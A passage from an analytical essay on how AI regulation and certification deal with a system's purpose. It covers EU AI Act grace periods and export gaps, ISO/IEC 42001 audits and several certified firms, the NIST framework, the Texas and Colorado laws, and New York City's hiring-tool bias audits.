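| 2 December 2027 | The rules for listed uses start to apply | No |
| March 2029 | The company sells the unchanged version to fifty more employers | No |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for systems meant for public authorities passes | Only if the company also offers it to public authorities |
| June 2031 | The company releases a version that ranks applicants in a new way | Yes, for the new version |

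The grace period has no end date for private customers, so the company could still sell the first version in 2040. But a competitor that launches nearly identical software on 3 December 2027 has to complete a conformity assessment first.

The bans apply to old systems as well as new ones, so the grace period does not protect a system with a banned purpose. The EU's own large databases, including those for borders and visas, have a separate deadline. AI components in service in them before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply.

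Transitional rules like this are common in product law. The European Union defends this one as giving providers time and legal certainty, and it would be harsh to make a company withdraw a product that was legal when customers bought it. But letting one early unit protect all later ones does more than protect existing customers. It gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged.

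This is a particular problem for AI, because many companies retrain their models regularly. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change in design as essentially the same as a "substantial modification". That term excludes changes that the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment, but an old system never had one. If a company discovers that its software marks down applicants with foreign surnames, retraining the model to fix this might therefore end the grace period, while leaving the fault in place would not. Discrimination law should still give the company a reason to fix the fault, if an applicant finds out about it.

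### Building a banned system for export

A company in Lyon could develop social scoring software and sell it only to a government outside the EU. Article 3 defines placing a system on the market as supplying the Union market, and putting it into service as supplying it for use in the Union. Selling the software abroad therefore does not appear to break the ban. The high-risk rules depend on the same definitions, so software made only for export doesn't need a conformity assessment either.

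The answer might differ if the company ran the scoring itself on servers in France. The Act applies to deployers located in the EU, and an authority could argue that the company was using the system, not just selling it. The company would presumably reply that its client was the deployer.

Legislators knew about the gap. In December 2023, during the final negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* criticised them for being willing to allow exports of technologies they wanted to ban at home. Mher Hakobyan, an Amnesty adviser on AI, called this a "flagrant double-standard". After the political deal, Amnesty complained that legislators had failed to ban exports of harmful AI, including systems for social scoring.

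The defence is that the AI Act regulates the EU's internal market, as product laws normally do, and that other countries make their own rules. This argument is stronger for technical standards than for bans. A country can reasonably choose its own safety margin for lifts. But the Commission considers the banned practices to violate fundamental rights by their nature, and it is hard to see why that should depend on where the victims live. There is also a precedent in EU law for banning exports based on purpose, a 2019 regulation that covers goods with no practical use except execution or torture.

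Export control law fills part of the gap. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed technologies with both civilian and military uses. It also requires one for unlisted cyber-surveillance tools if the authorities tell the exporter that a buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks show that a buyer intends such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

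Export officials can therefore consider who will use a system and for what, which a notified body generally cannot. But the rule on unlisted tools covers only technology specially designed for covert surveillance through information or telecommunications systems. Some facial recognition software may fit that description. Software that openly scores citizens from tax records and parking fines probably does not, so the company in Lyon could sell it without a licence.

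## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The company in Lyon that sells social scoring software to a foreign government could also apply for an AI certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, "regardless of size, type and nature". It covers the organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which it runs its AI work. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

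### From the scope to the statement of applicability

To apply, the Lyon company first decides which of its activities the management system covers. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a single department can count as the organisation, and that a new business may qualify before it is fully operating. However, the certifier must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the Lyon company could leave out its payroll office but probably not the team that collects citizens' tax records.

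A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must consider the intended purpose of its AI systems. A note to this requirement lists examples of outside issues that can be relevant, including legal bans on certain uses of AI and local values and ethics. Notes in ISO standards are explanatory, so the company doesn't have to work through these examples.

Top management then writes an AI policy, which must be "appropriate to the purpose of the organization" and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. For a company that scores citizens, an appropriate policy would presumably help it score them well. The company's AI objectives must be consistent with the policy and, if practicable, measurable. One objective might be to attach fewer than one score in a thousand to the wrong person.

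Next, the company assesses its risks against its own criteria for what is acceptable. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and an effect as a deviation from what was expected. This definition fits harm from malfunction better than harm from correct operation. A mix-up that gives a woman her neighbour's parking fines is clearly a deviation, but it is harder to identify one when the government keeps low scorers off trains as planned.

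A separate impact assessment makes up for much of this. The company must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must therefore record that some people will be unable to take the train to work, and consider this when it assesses risks. It does not have to publish the assessment or consult the people who will receive the scores. The standard's guidance recommends consulting experts, such as researchers, subject specialists and users, where necessary.

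ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), also called ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detailed advice on these assessments. It includes a template and sections on a system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, and its benefits and harms. Another section covers setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, so a company that follows it could decide that some uses need special approval. But because ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, an auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring it.

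The company then chooses its controls, the measures it will take to manage the risks. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, lists 38 controls in Annex A. They include recording where data came from, keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company can add other controls and leave out any it finds unnecessary in its risk assessment. For example, a firm that only buys AI may not need some of the controls on development.

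It records these choices in a statement of applicability and justifies including or excluding each control. The standard's main clauses are mandatory, so no company can exclude the impact assessment. Finally, designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk. At the Lyon company, these managers may well be the people who negotiated the contract.

### The audit and the certificate

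Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), which adds rules for AI. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI or carry out the client's internal audits. Auditors need at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They must also know the legal obligations that apply to AI.

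The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier studies the documents, checks whether the company is ready for stage 2 and writes a report. In stage 2, auditors determine whether the management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor of certifiers, lists interviews, observation and the review of records as the methods auditors must use. The rules do not require them to test the AI software. The client can say that its source code or raw data are too confidential to show, and the certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without them.

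A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor must tie each one to a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it, so general unease about a client does not count. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. An example could be having no impact assessments at all, whereas a minor nonconformity might be failing to update a single assessment on schedule. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities, but it only has to accept the client's plan for correcting minor ones.

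Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier then audits the client at least once a calendar year, with a full recertification audit in the third year. It can investigate complaints at short notice, and it must suspend the certificate if the management system fails seriously or persistently.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. A customer can therefore learn that the Lyon company has version 3 of its statement, but may have to ask the company for the document to see what it contains. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

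### The provisions closest to purpose

Several provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation to think about what its AI is for and whom it affects. The table shows what an auditor could object to under each.

| Provision | What the organisation must do | Example of a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4.1 | Consider the intended purpose of its AI systems | It never considered what one of its systems was for |
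| Clause 6.1.4 | Assess the consequences of intended use and foreseeable misuse | It assessed only misuse |
| Control A.5.5 | Assess and document potential effects on society | It has no record of these effects |
| Control A.9.3 | Set objectives for responsible use | It set none |
| Control A.9.4 | Ensure that the AI system is used as intended | Staff use the system for something else |

The three controls apply only if the organisation has included them in its statement of applicability. Control A.9.4 requires the system to be used as intended, whatever the intended use is. The Lyon company's staff would breach this control if they used the scoring software to find families in need of food aid and the documentation did not mention that use.

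The guidance in Annex B goes further and recommends considering effects on human rights, people's legal position and their life opportunities, along with the needs of children, older people and workers. But organisations that depart from the guidance do not have to explain why in their statement of applicability. The standard defines 26 terms but not "responsible", so organisations set objectives for responsible use according to their own understanding of the word.

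### Whether an auditor could refuse

Suppose the auditor at the Lyon company is appalled, but the documents are in order, the impact assessment openly describes people losing access to trains, and the managers have accepted the risk.

The auditor might start with the law, since one aim of the audit is to determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations. A company that openly sold emotion recognition to EU employers for monitoring staff would probably receive a major nonconformity, because its processes missed an obvious ban. However, under the rules such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and the Lyon company's exports do not appear to break the AI Act.

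The company's own promises might help more. If its AI policy promised never to restrict anyone's freedom of movement, the auditor could record a nonconformity because of the trains. The company could then redesign the software or delete the promise. A company that promises little therefore has fewer ways to fail, although customers who ask for the policy may prefer a stricter one.

The auditor could also object if the impact assessment left out an obvious harm, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the risk assessment adequately reflects the client's activities. Here the company has already included the harm. If it had not, it could add a paragraph describing the harm and have its managers accept that risk too.

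Auditors who find signs of an immediate and significant risk, for example to safety, must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier, which can end the audit. At Logan-Nolan, the mulching company, the auditor would have to tell management that its drones were collecting people, which management would already know. The rule is useful when a client does not know about a hazard, but it was probably not written for a client whose product is the hazard.

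The most practical time for a certifier to refuse is before the audit, when it can decline an application if it documents its reasons and explains them to the applicant. The rules direct it to consider practical matters such as its competence and threats to its impartiality, but they do not appear to forbid declining on ethical grounds. Such a refusal would be a business decision rather than an audit finding, and the Lyon company could apply to another certifier. The public might never hear about the refusal, because certifiers generally have to keep client information confidential.

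The standard does not require the purpose of an AI system to be acceptable. An auditor could still argue that the standard exists to help organisations use AI responsibly, and that nobody can score citizens responsibly. This moral argument is respectable, but it would probably fail on appeal because the auditor would have to name a requirement that the company had not met.

That omission is easier to defend in a standard meant for hospitals, banks and weapons companies, since its drafters could hardly have agreed on a list of acceptable purposes. The paperwork doesn't stop the sale, but it has some value. An engineer who is asked to build the train ban can point to the impact assessment and use the company's channel for reporting concerns. A court or journalist may later obtain the same document, which makes it harder for the managers to claim they didn't know what they were selling.

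### Three certificates

Three companies with controversial or potentially lethal lines of business have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Facewatch supplies live facial recognition to UK shops (Retail Focus, *Facewatch claims world first with AI governance certification*). Corsight AI develops facial recognition for police forces and businesses (Corsight AI announcement). Accelleo provides AI to the defence sector (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, audited Accelleo.

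| Company | Certified | Certifier | Scope as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facewatch | June 2026 | Tempo Audits | Design, operation, governance and continual improvement of the AI management system for its facial recognition alerts and "Subject of Interest" database; AI tools used across the company; its roles as AI provider, customer, partner and producer |
| Corsight AI | March 2025 | Not named | Not stated |
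| Accelleo | April 2026 | BSI | Its "full-stack AI offering", including advisory services, its own and commercial AI technologies, and defence-grade computing infrastructure hosted in the UK |

### Facewatch in the shops

Facewatch's software compares the faces of people entering a shop with a watchlist, which the company calls its Subject of Interest database, and alerts staff to a match. SecurityBrief UK reports that more than 125 retailers with thousands of stores use it. Tempo Audits found no major or minor nonconformities and described the management system as "mature, well-governed and thoughtfully designed". The auditor also highlighted the company's mandatory human review at important points.

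The company argues that shops face sustained theft and violence, and that its alerts help protect their workers. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, says live facial recognition will keep people's confidence only if it is "governed as rigorously as it is engineered". This is a reasonable argument for an audit, and shop workers who have been threatened by the same man three times have a good claim to some warning.

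Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, complained to the UK data protection regulator in 2022 about the use of Facewatch in Southern Co-op shops. The group objects that the cameras scan every customer, nearly all of them innocent, and that private companies can put people on a shared watchlist without a trial. In 2025 the BBC reported that two Home Bargains shops in Manchester had told a woman to leave. The watchlist recorded her as having stolen about £10 worth of toilet roll, which she had paid for.

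The software recognised the right woman, but the accusation against her was mistaken. A management system could reduce such mistakes by requiring better evidence before a shop adds anyone to the list, and an auditor could check whether staff follow that procedure. Facewatch also has to consider in its impact assessment how scanning everyone affects shoppers, but if its managers accept that effect, Tempo Audits has no obvious requirement to cite against their decision. Tempo Audits could therefore find no nonconformities even if Big Brother Watch is right to object to scanning everyone.

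The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did consider the purpose. It investigated Facewatch, raised concerns, and closed the case in March 2023 after the company agreed to changes, such as concentrating the watchlist on repeat offenders and people involved in significant offences. It was satisfied that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime, but stressed that this was not general approval for facial recognition in shops. The regulator had the authority to decide whether preventing shoplifting could justify processing shoppers' faces, though Big Brother Watch disagrees with the outcome.

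Facewatch also has an older certificate that is more relevant to purpose. In 2023 it was certified against the UK's surveillance camera code, whose first principle requires a legitimate aim and a pressing need. In Biometric Update's *Facewatch gets UK code of practice certification for live retail facial recognition*, the surveillance camera commissioner, Fraser Sampson, said that his scheme could reassure the public that intrusive cameras were "demonstrably operated ethically and legitimately to an appropriate standard". The scheme's assessors may not have tested the need for each camera strictly, but they had a principle under which to question it, which Tempo Audits did not have in 2026.

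An accreditation body can check whether a certifier is competent and impartial, but certifiers can issue certificates without being accredited. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, issued Tempo Audits a *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) in April 2025 that covers only information security certification. UKAS may have extended it to AI before the Facewatch audit 14 months later. Customers can check whether the current schedule covers AI.

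### Corsight AI and Gaza

In March 2024, a year before Corsight AI announced its certificate, *The New York Times* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using the company's software in Gaza. Corsight AI declined to comment to the newspaper.

Corsight AI's announcement of its certificate does not mention Gaza. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that requires organisations to explain how their algorithms reach conclusions, and promotes the company's own "explainability module". None of the 38 controls in Annex A requires such explanations, and the guidance only lists explainability among the areas an impact assessment can consider. The announcement also warns that companies without the certificate may face "significant regulatory challenges", although the standard is voluntary. The trade press repeated the claim about explainability, for example in Biometric Update's *Corsight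 first in facial recognition certified to ISO AI explainability standard*.

Without a published scope, outsiders cannot tell whether the audited management system covers military customers. If it does, the company should have assessed the effects of military use on the people whose faces its customers scan. The auditors could check that it had done so, but they could not fail the company for having the Israeli army as a client. The unidentified certifier also did its work before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025.

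Corsight AI has since had its software tested. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* explains that BSI analysed the company's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that they perform as the company says they do. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* adds that the evaluation covered bias and performance with degraded data. This evaluation is more relevant than a management audit to someone the software might mistake for a wanted person. It would not help people who object to an army scanning their faces at all, and software that works better on poor images can identify more of them.

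### Accelleo and defence

A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover military systems, which are outside the EU AI Act and its mandatory assessments. For a British defence company such as Accelleo, the certificate may be one of the few independent checks on AI governance that customers can see.

BSI audited Accelleo's AI governance, risk management and project delivery, and presented the certificate on 22 April 2026. UKAS and its Dutch counterpart had accredited BSI for this work in 2025, and BSI says it was the first certifier to achieve this.

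The scope is broad but reveals little about purpose. "Advisory services" might mean helping an army forecast its demand for boots or choose its targets, and BSI's announcement does not specify which. There may be good security reasons for this, but a reader learns only that Accelleo manages its AI in a structured way, not what the AI does. Much the same is true of arms makers' ISO 9001 certificates, which cover quality management.

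BSI's Omkar Joshi says that Accelleo is "helping to set the benchmark for trusted AI in high-assurance environments". A defence ministry could reasonably trust the company more after the audit, since it wants to know that its supplier controls changes and keeps records, but people targeted by a weapon have no reason to find this reassuring.

### What certified companies tell the public

Certifiers must have enforceable agreements that forbid clients from making misleading statements about their certification or implying that it applies to a product. They must also respond to misleading references by requesting corrections or, in serious cases, withdrawing the certificate. Under these rules, Fisher's claim that Facewatch manages its AI through an "independently audited governance framework" is accurate, but Corsight AI's statements about explainability are harder to defend.

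Many claims fall between the two. Behavox, whose software monitors employees' communications for financial firms, told A-Team Insight that its certificate "validates our deep commitment to ethical AI". An auditor can verify that a company has an ethics policy and follows it, but not that the policy is ethical. Yet a certifier would find it awkward to correct Behavox, because ISO's own help pages present the standard as "AI management systems for ethical and responsible AI".

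Such language could mislead people if they take a certificate as approval of a system's purpose. Researchers could test whether they do by showing participants the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate next to a translation app, a shop's facial recognition system and the Lyon company's scoring software, and asking what the auditor had approved. If many participants answered that the auditor had approved the scoring of citizens, the sentence about product labelling on the certificate would need a second sentence about purpose.

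## Audits in the United States and the NIST framework

An organisation can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without deciding whether its AI system should exist. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations that follow its AI Risk Management Framework to make that decision, but nobody checks what they decide. Texas has since tied a legal defence to NIST's work. New York City instead requires employers to commission an audit of their hiring software, which consists of calculating a few ratios.

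### Govern, map, measure and manage

A supermarket chain with shops in Texas, Colorado and New York City might want to buy software that scores recorded job interviews and predicts how reliable each applicant would be as an employee. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 outcomes, grouped under four functions, that such an organisation can work towards.

| Function | What the organisation does | At the supermarket chain |
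|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and makes people responsible for AI risks | Puts the head of personnel in charge of hiring software |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for and whom it could affect | Records that the software will score 20,000 applicants a year, many of them teenagers |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Checks whether people with high scores turn up for work |
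| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, then deals with the risks | Buys the software or goes back to reading application forms |

Several outcomes concern purpose. Under MAP 1.1, the organisation documents the system's "intended purposes", the relevant laws and social norms, and the system's possible effects on people. MAP 2.3 includes construct validation, or checking that a test measures what it is supposed to. The chain would need evidence that applicants who speak confidently on video also arrive on time.

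MAP 3.2 covers the costs of a system's functionality as well as its errors, so it includes harm done when the system works correctly. If every supermarket in town bought the same software, an applicant it correctly scored as unreliable might never get a first job. Under MANAGE 2.1, the chain should also consider alternatives that do not use AI.

Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Nothing in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems expressly obliges a provider to consider abandoning its product. On paper, the American framework therefore comes closer than the European law to assessing whether a system's purpose is permissible.

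### A decision for the organisation

The organisation makes this decision by its own standards. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. If no law or industry guideline sets a limit, the organisation should define a reasonable one.

As under Article 9 of the AI Act, other people bear much of the risk. If the software wrongly rejects 500 applicants who would have been good employees, the chain can easily tolerate that because it has plenty of other applicants.

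NIST describes some risks as unacceptable, for example where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible. It says development and deployment should then stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Logan-Nolan, the fictional company that mulches old people, would therefore have to ground its drones. But NIST treats the stop as temporary, and the company would decide when it had managed the risk well enough to start again.

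NIST could not easily do much more. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant to be "use-case agnostic", and no single limit would suit both a cancer clinic and a music app. NIST is also a technical agency without a mandate to decide which businesses Americans may run. Writing down the reasons for a decision can still make managers more careful, particularly if they expect a lawyer to read those reasons later. However, a documented decision achieves the outcome in MANAGE 1.1 whether it is to go ahead or to stop.

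### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. The instruction affects one of the framework's outcomes, on workforce diversity, and may affect another, on the environmental cost of training models. MAP 1.1 and MANAGE 1.1 do not mention these subjects directly, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing the decision about whether to proceed.

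NIST is also adapting the framework to particular fields. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile on 7 April 2026. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework by its old name at the end of September 2026.

The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, also uses the new term. It has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence" in ordinary business such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework's first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", so banks should expect examiners to ask what their AI is for.

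### What a private attestation asserts

NIST does not issue certificates. Modulos' *NIST AI RMF*, a software vendor's guide, warns that consultants who offer "NIST AI RMF certification" are referring to private training certificates, which show that somebody passed a course. The warning is slightly too broad, because some private bodies assess AI under their own schemes that draw on the framework. The RAI Institute, for example, describes its certification programme as aligned with NIST's concepts and approach.

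A company can also declare itself aligned with the framework and pay an accountancy or consulting firm to examine the declaration. But the framework contains no requirements that a company could fail. NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist, and says in its FAQ that organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of its detailed suggestions as they like. Before anyone can assess alignment, someone has to choose which outcomes to assess and decide what evidence would be enough. If companies make that choice themselves, one may pick twelve outcomes and a competitor seventy, and both can advertise their alignment.

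For MANAGE 1.1, an assessor could ask the supermarket chain for the minutes of the meeting that approved the interview software. If the minutes show that the directors discussed it briefly and voted yes, the chain has made its determination. The assessor can criticise the directors' haste, but the framework has no standard for judging their decision wrong. A careful attestation is therefore a statement that an organisation followed a specified set of practices on a specified date. A customer who sees only the word "aligned" does not know which practices those were.

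### Texas bans uses by intent

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act on 22 June 2025, as IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reports, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* reports that legislators cut back the first version of the bill, which would have regulated high-risk systems extensively. The main part of the final Act is a list of bans, now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*.

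| Banned practice | Who must comply | Intent or purpose required |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | The developer or deployer intentionally aims to do so |
| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate treatment, or infringes rights | Government bodies | To assign a social score |
| Identifying individuals from biometric data or online images without consent, where this infringes their rights | Government bodies | To identify a specific person |
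| Infringing constitutional rights | Everyone | This is the sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination | Everyone, with special rules for banks and insurers | To discriminate |
| Making child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Everyone | This is the sole intent |
| Sexual text chats in which the system imitates a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution |

These bans depend on purpose, like those in Article 5 of the AI Act, but most are harder to break. A Texas city may not use the Lyon company's social scoring software, but a landlord there may if they do not intend to discriminate unlawfully. The words "sole intent" narrow two of the bans further, so the maker of an app that undresses people in photographs could argue that the ban does not apply because it also built the app for trying on swimwear.

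Intent matters most in the Texas act's ban on discrimination. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to show intent. If the interview software rejected far more women than men, someone would still have to show that the supermarket chain meant to discriminate.

The Texas attorney general enforces the act and, after a complaint, can demand a description of a system's purpose, intended use and benefits. A court can then decide whether the real purpose was forbidden. Companies that join the state's testing programme must still obey the bans, because the legislature did not allow the programme to waive them.

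### Whether good process excuses a forbidden purpose

Modulos describes alignment with the NIST framework as supporting a defence in Texas. That is correct, but the defence is narrower than it sounds. Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's code, a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes there is a violation
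- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework

Compliance with NIST's profile is therefore a condition of the fourth route, and it protects only those who have discovered a violation. Suppose the chain's directors order the software's developers to mark down everyone over fifty, knowing that this is illegal. Even if their risk policies are flawless, the directors have not discovered the violation through an internal review, because they knew the purpose from the start.

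The defence fits much better when a regional manager sets up the age rule without telling anyone and the chain's annual review finds it. The company could then escape liability for a purpose it never approved. Protecting such companies makes sense, because otherwise they would have a reason not to look for rules like this.

A company could try to abuse the defence, because the text does not expressly require the defendant to stop the violation, report it or discover it before the attorney general does. The directors could commission a review that "discovers" their own instruction, then claim the protection. A court would probably reject this, since people cannot ordinarily discover what they already know, but the legislature could have settled the point with a few more words. It is also unclear what it means to comply "substantially" with guidance that lets organisations choose what to follow.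 A private attestation might serve as evidence, but nothing in the act makes it conclusive.

A company with a forbidden purpose has a better chance of escaping punishment through the cure period. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent another, the attorney general may not sue, even if the violation was deliberate. The directors who excluded older applicants for a year could delete the rule after receiving the notice and argue that they had cured the problem, although the applicants would still not have the jobs.

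The act lets a court impose $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable violation, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable one, but it does not define the difference. A year of deliberate discrimination seems likely to count as incurable. If a court disagreed, a company could pursue a banned purpose until it received notice of the violation, then avoid a penalty by curing it.

In Texas, following a good process does not make a forbidden purpose lawful. It can protect an organisation from liability when someone within the organisation, but not the organisation itself, had that purpose. Prompt repairs may protect even an organisation that meant to break the law.

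### Colorado after the repeal

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, aimed at algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care, and deployers had to run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact. The act offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and also followed a recognised framework such as NIST's, although Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* describes these as alternatives. The Texas text does not require companies to fix the violation.

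Colorado replaced the act before that defence took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that companies complained about the burden, x.AI sued, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it.

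The new act removes the duties to manage risks and assess impact, and appears to remove the framework defence too. Until 2030, companies instead have 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. Unlike in Texas, the attorney general can refuse this cure period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires the supermarket chain to tell applicants that it uses software to help decide whom to hire. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can correct false facts, such as a wrong employment date, and can ask for a human to reconsider, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The applicant has no right to have the score itself corrected, so someone whom the software rates as unreliable because of a nervous voice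 can only ask for the human review.

Colorado's act comes closest to addressing purpose where it requires developers to give customers a general statement of the software's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. It does not ban any of those uses. It also exempts chatbots not marketed for important decisions, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids such use. A developer's own account of its software's purpose therefore matters in Colorado much as it does in the EU.

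### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

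The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If the interview software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the chain could reach 0.8 by passing 20 more women or 25 fewer men. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool.

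The ratio also leaves out a good deal about the tool, as some invented figures show.

| Tool | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interview software | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| A much stricter version | 4% | 3% | 0.75 |
| The first version with a higher bar for men | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| A lottery | About 35% | About 35% | About 1.00 |

The third tool gets a perfect ratio without passing any more women. The lottery does about as well, although it measures nothing about the applicants. An auditor who follows the city's rules does not check whether the interview software predicts reliability, or whether a machine should judge teenagers by how they speak to a webcam. The audit does not cover age or disability either.

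If a tool scores people instead of passing or failing them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 55% of men and 45% of women do, the ratio is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the chain interviews only the 100 highest scorers out of 2,000, and 75 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The chain could still meet the law's requirement by publishing the 0.82.

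A narrow audit has some advantages. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, but no one could promise such agreement if they had to decide whether a tool was decent. The results are also public, unlike those of most conformity assessments under the AI Act. Federal discrimination law addresses part of what the audit leaves out, since an employer whose test excludes many more women than men generally has to show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. But someone has to bring a case first, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

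### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The supermarket chain would need no audit if it told its managers to give the score and the application form equal weight. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that did this from one that ignored the law or has no such software. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

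Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them. Lara Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor.

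Those studies describe the law's first year. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Better call handling would help, but applicants who never receive a notice probably do not know that software scored their interview, so they have no reason to call.

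## What product certification shows about purpose

A New York auditor can calculate the impact ratios for a hiring tool without considering whether employers should use it. People who assess weapons, roulette machines and breast implants have worked within similar limits for decades, and their experience shows what such checks can and cannot catch. Under a few other regimes, regulators judge a product's purpose or net benefit before allowing its sale, so those regimes are possible models for AI.

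### Quality management for arms makers

The Standards Institution of Israel (2023) certified the Yoqneam site of Elbit Systems Land, an Israeli arms manufacturer, against ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The certificate covers software and hardware "in the areas of artillery, weapons, ammunition and platforms upgrade". It ran until 12 November 2026, and the company may have renewed it since. A separate certificate from the same institution covers "Warfare Products", including missiles, rockets and explosives, at six other company sites.

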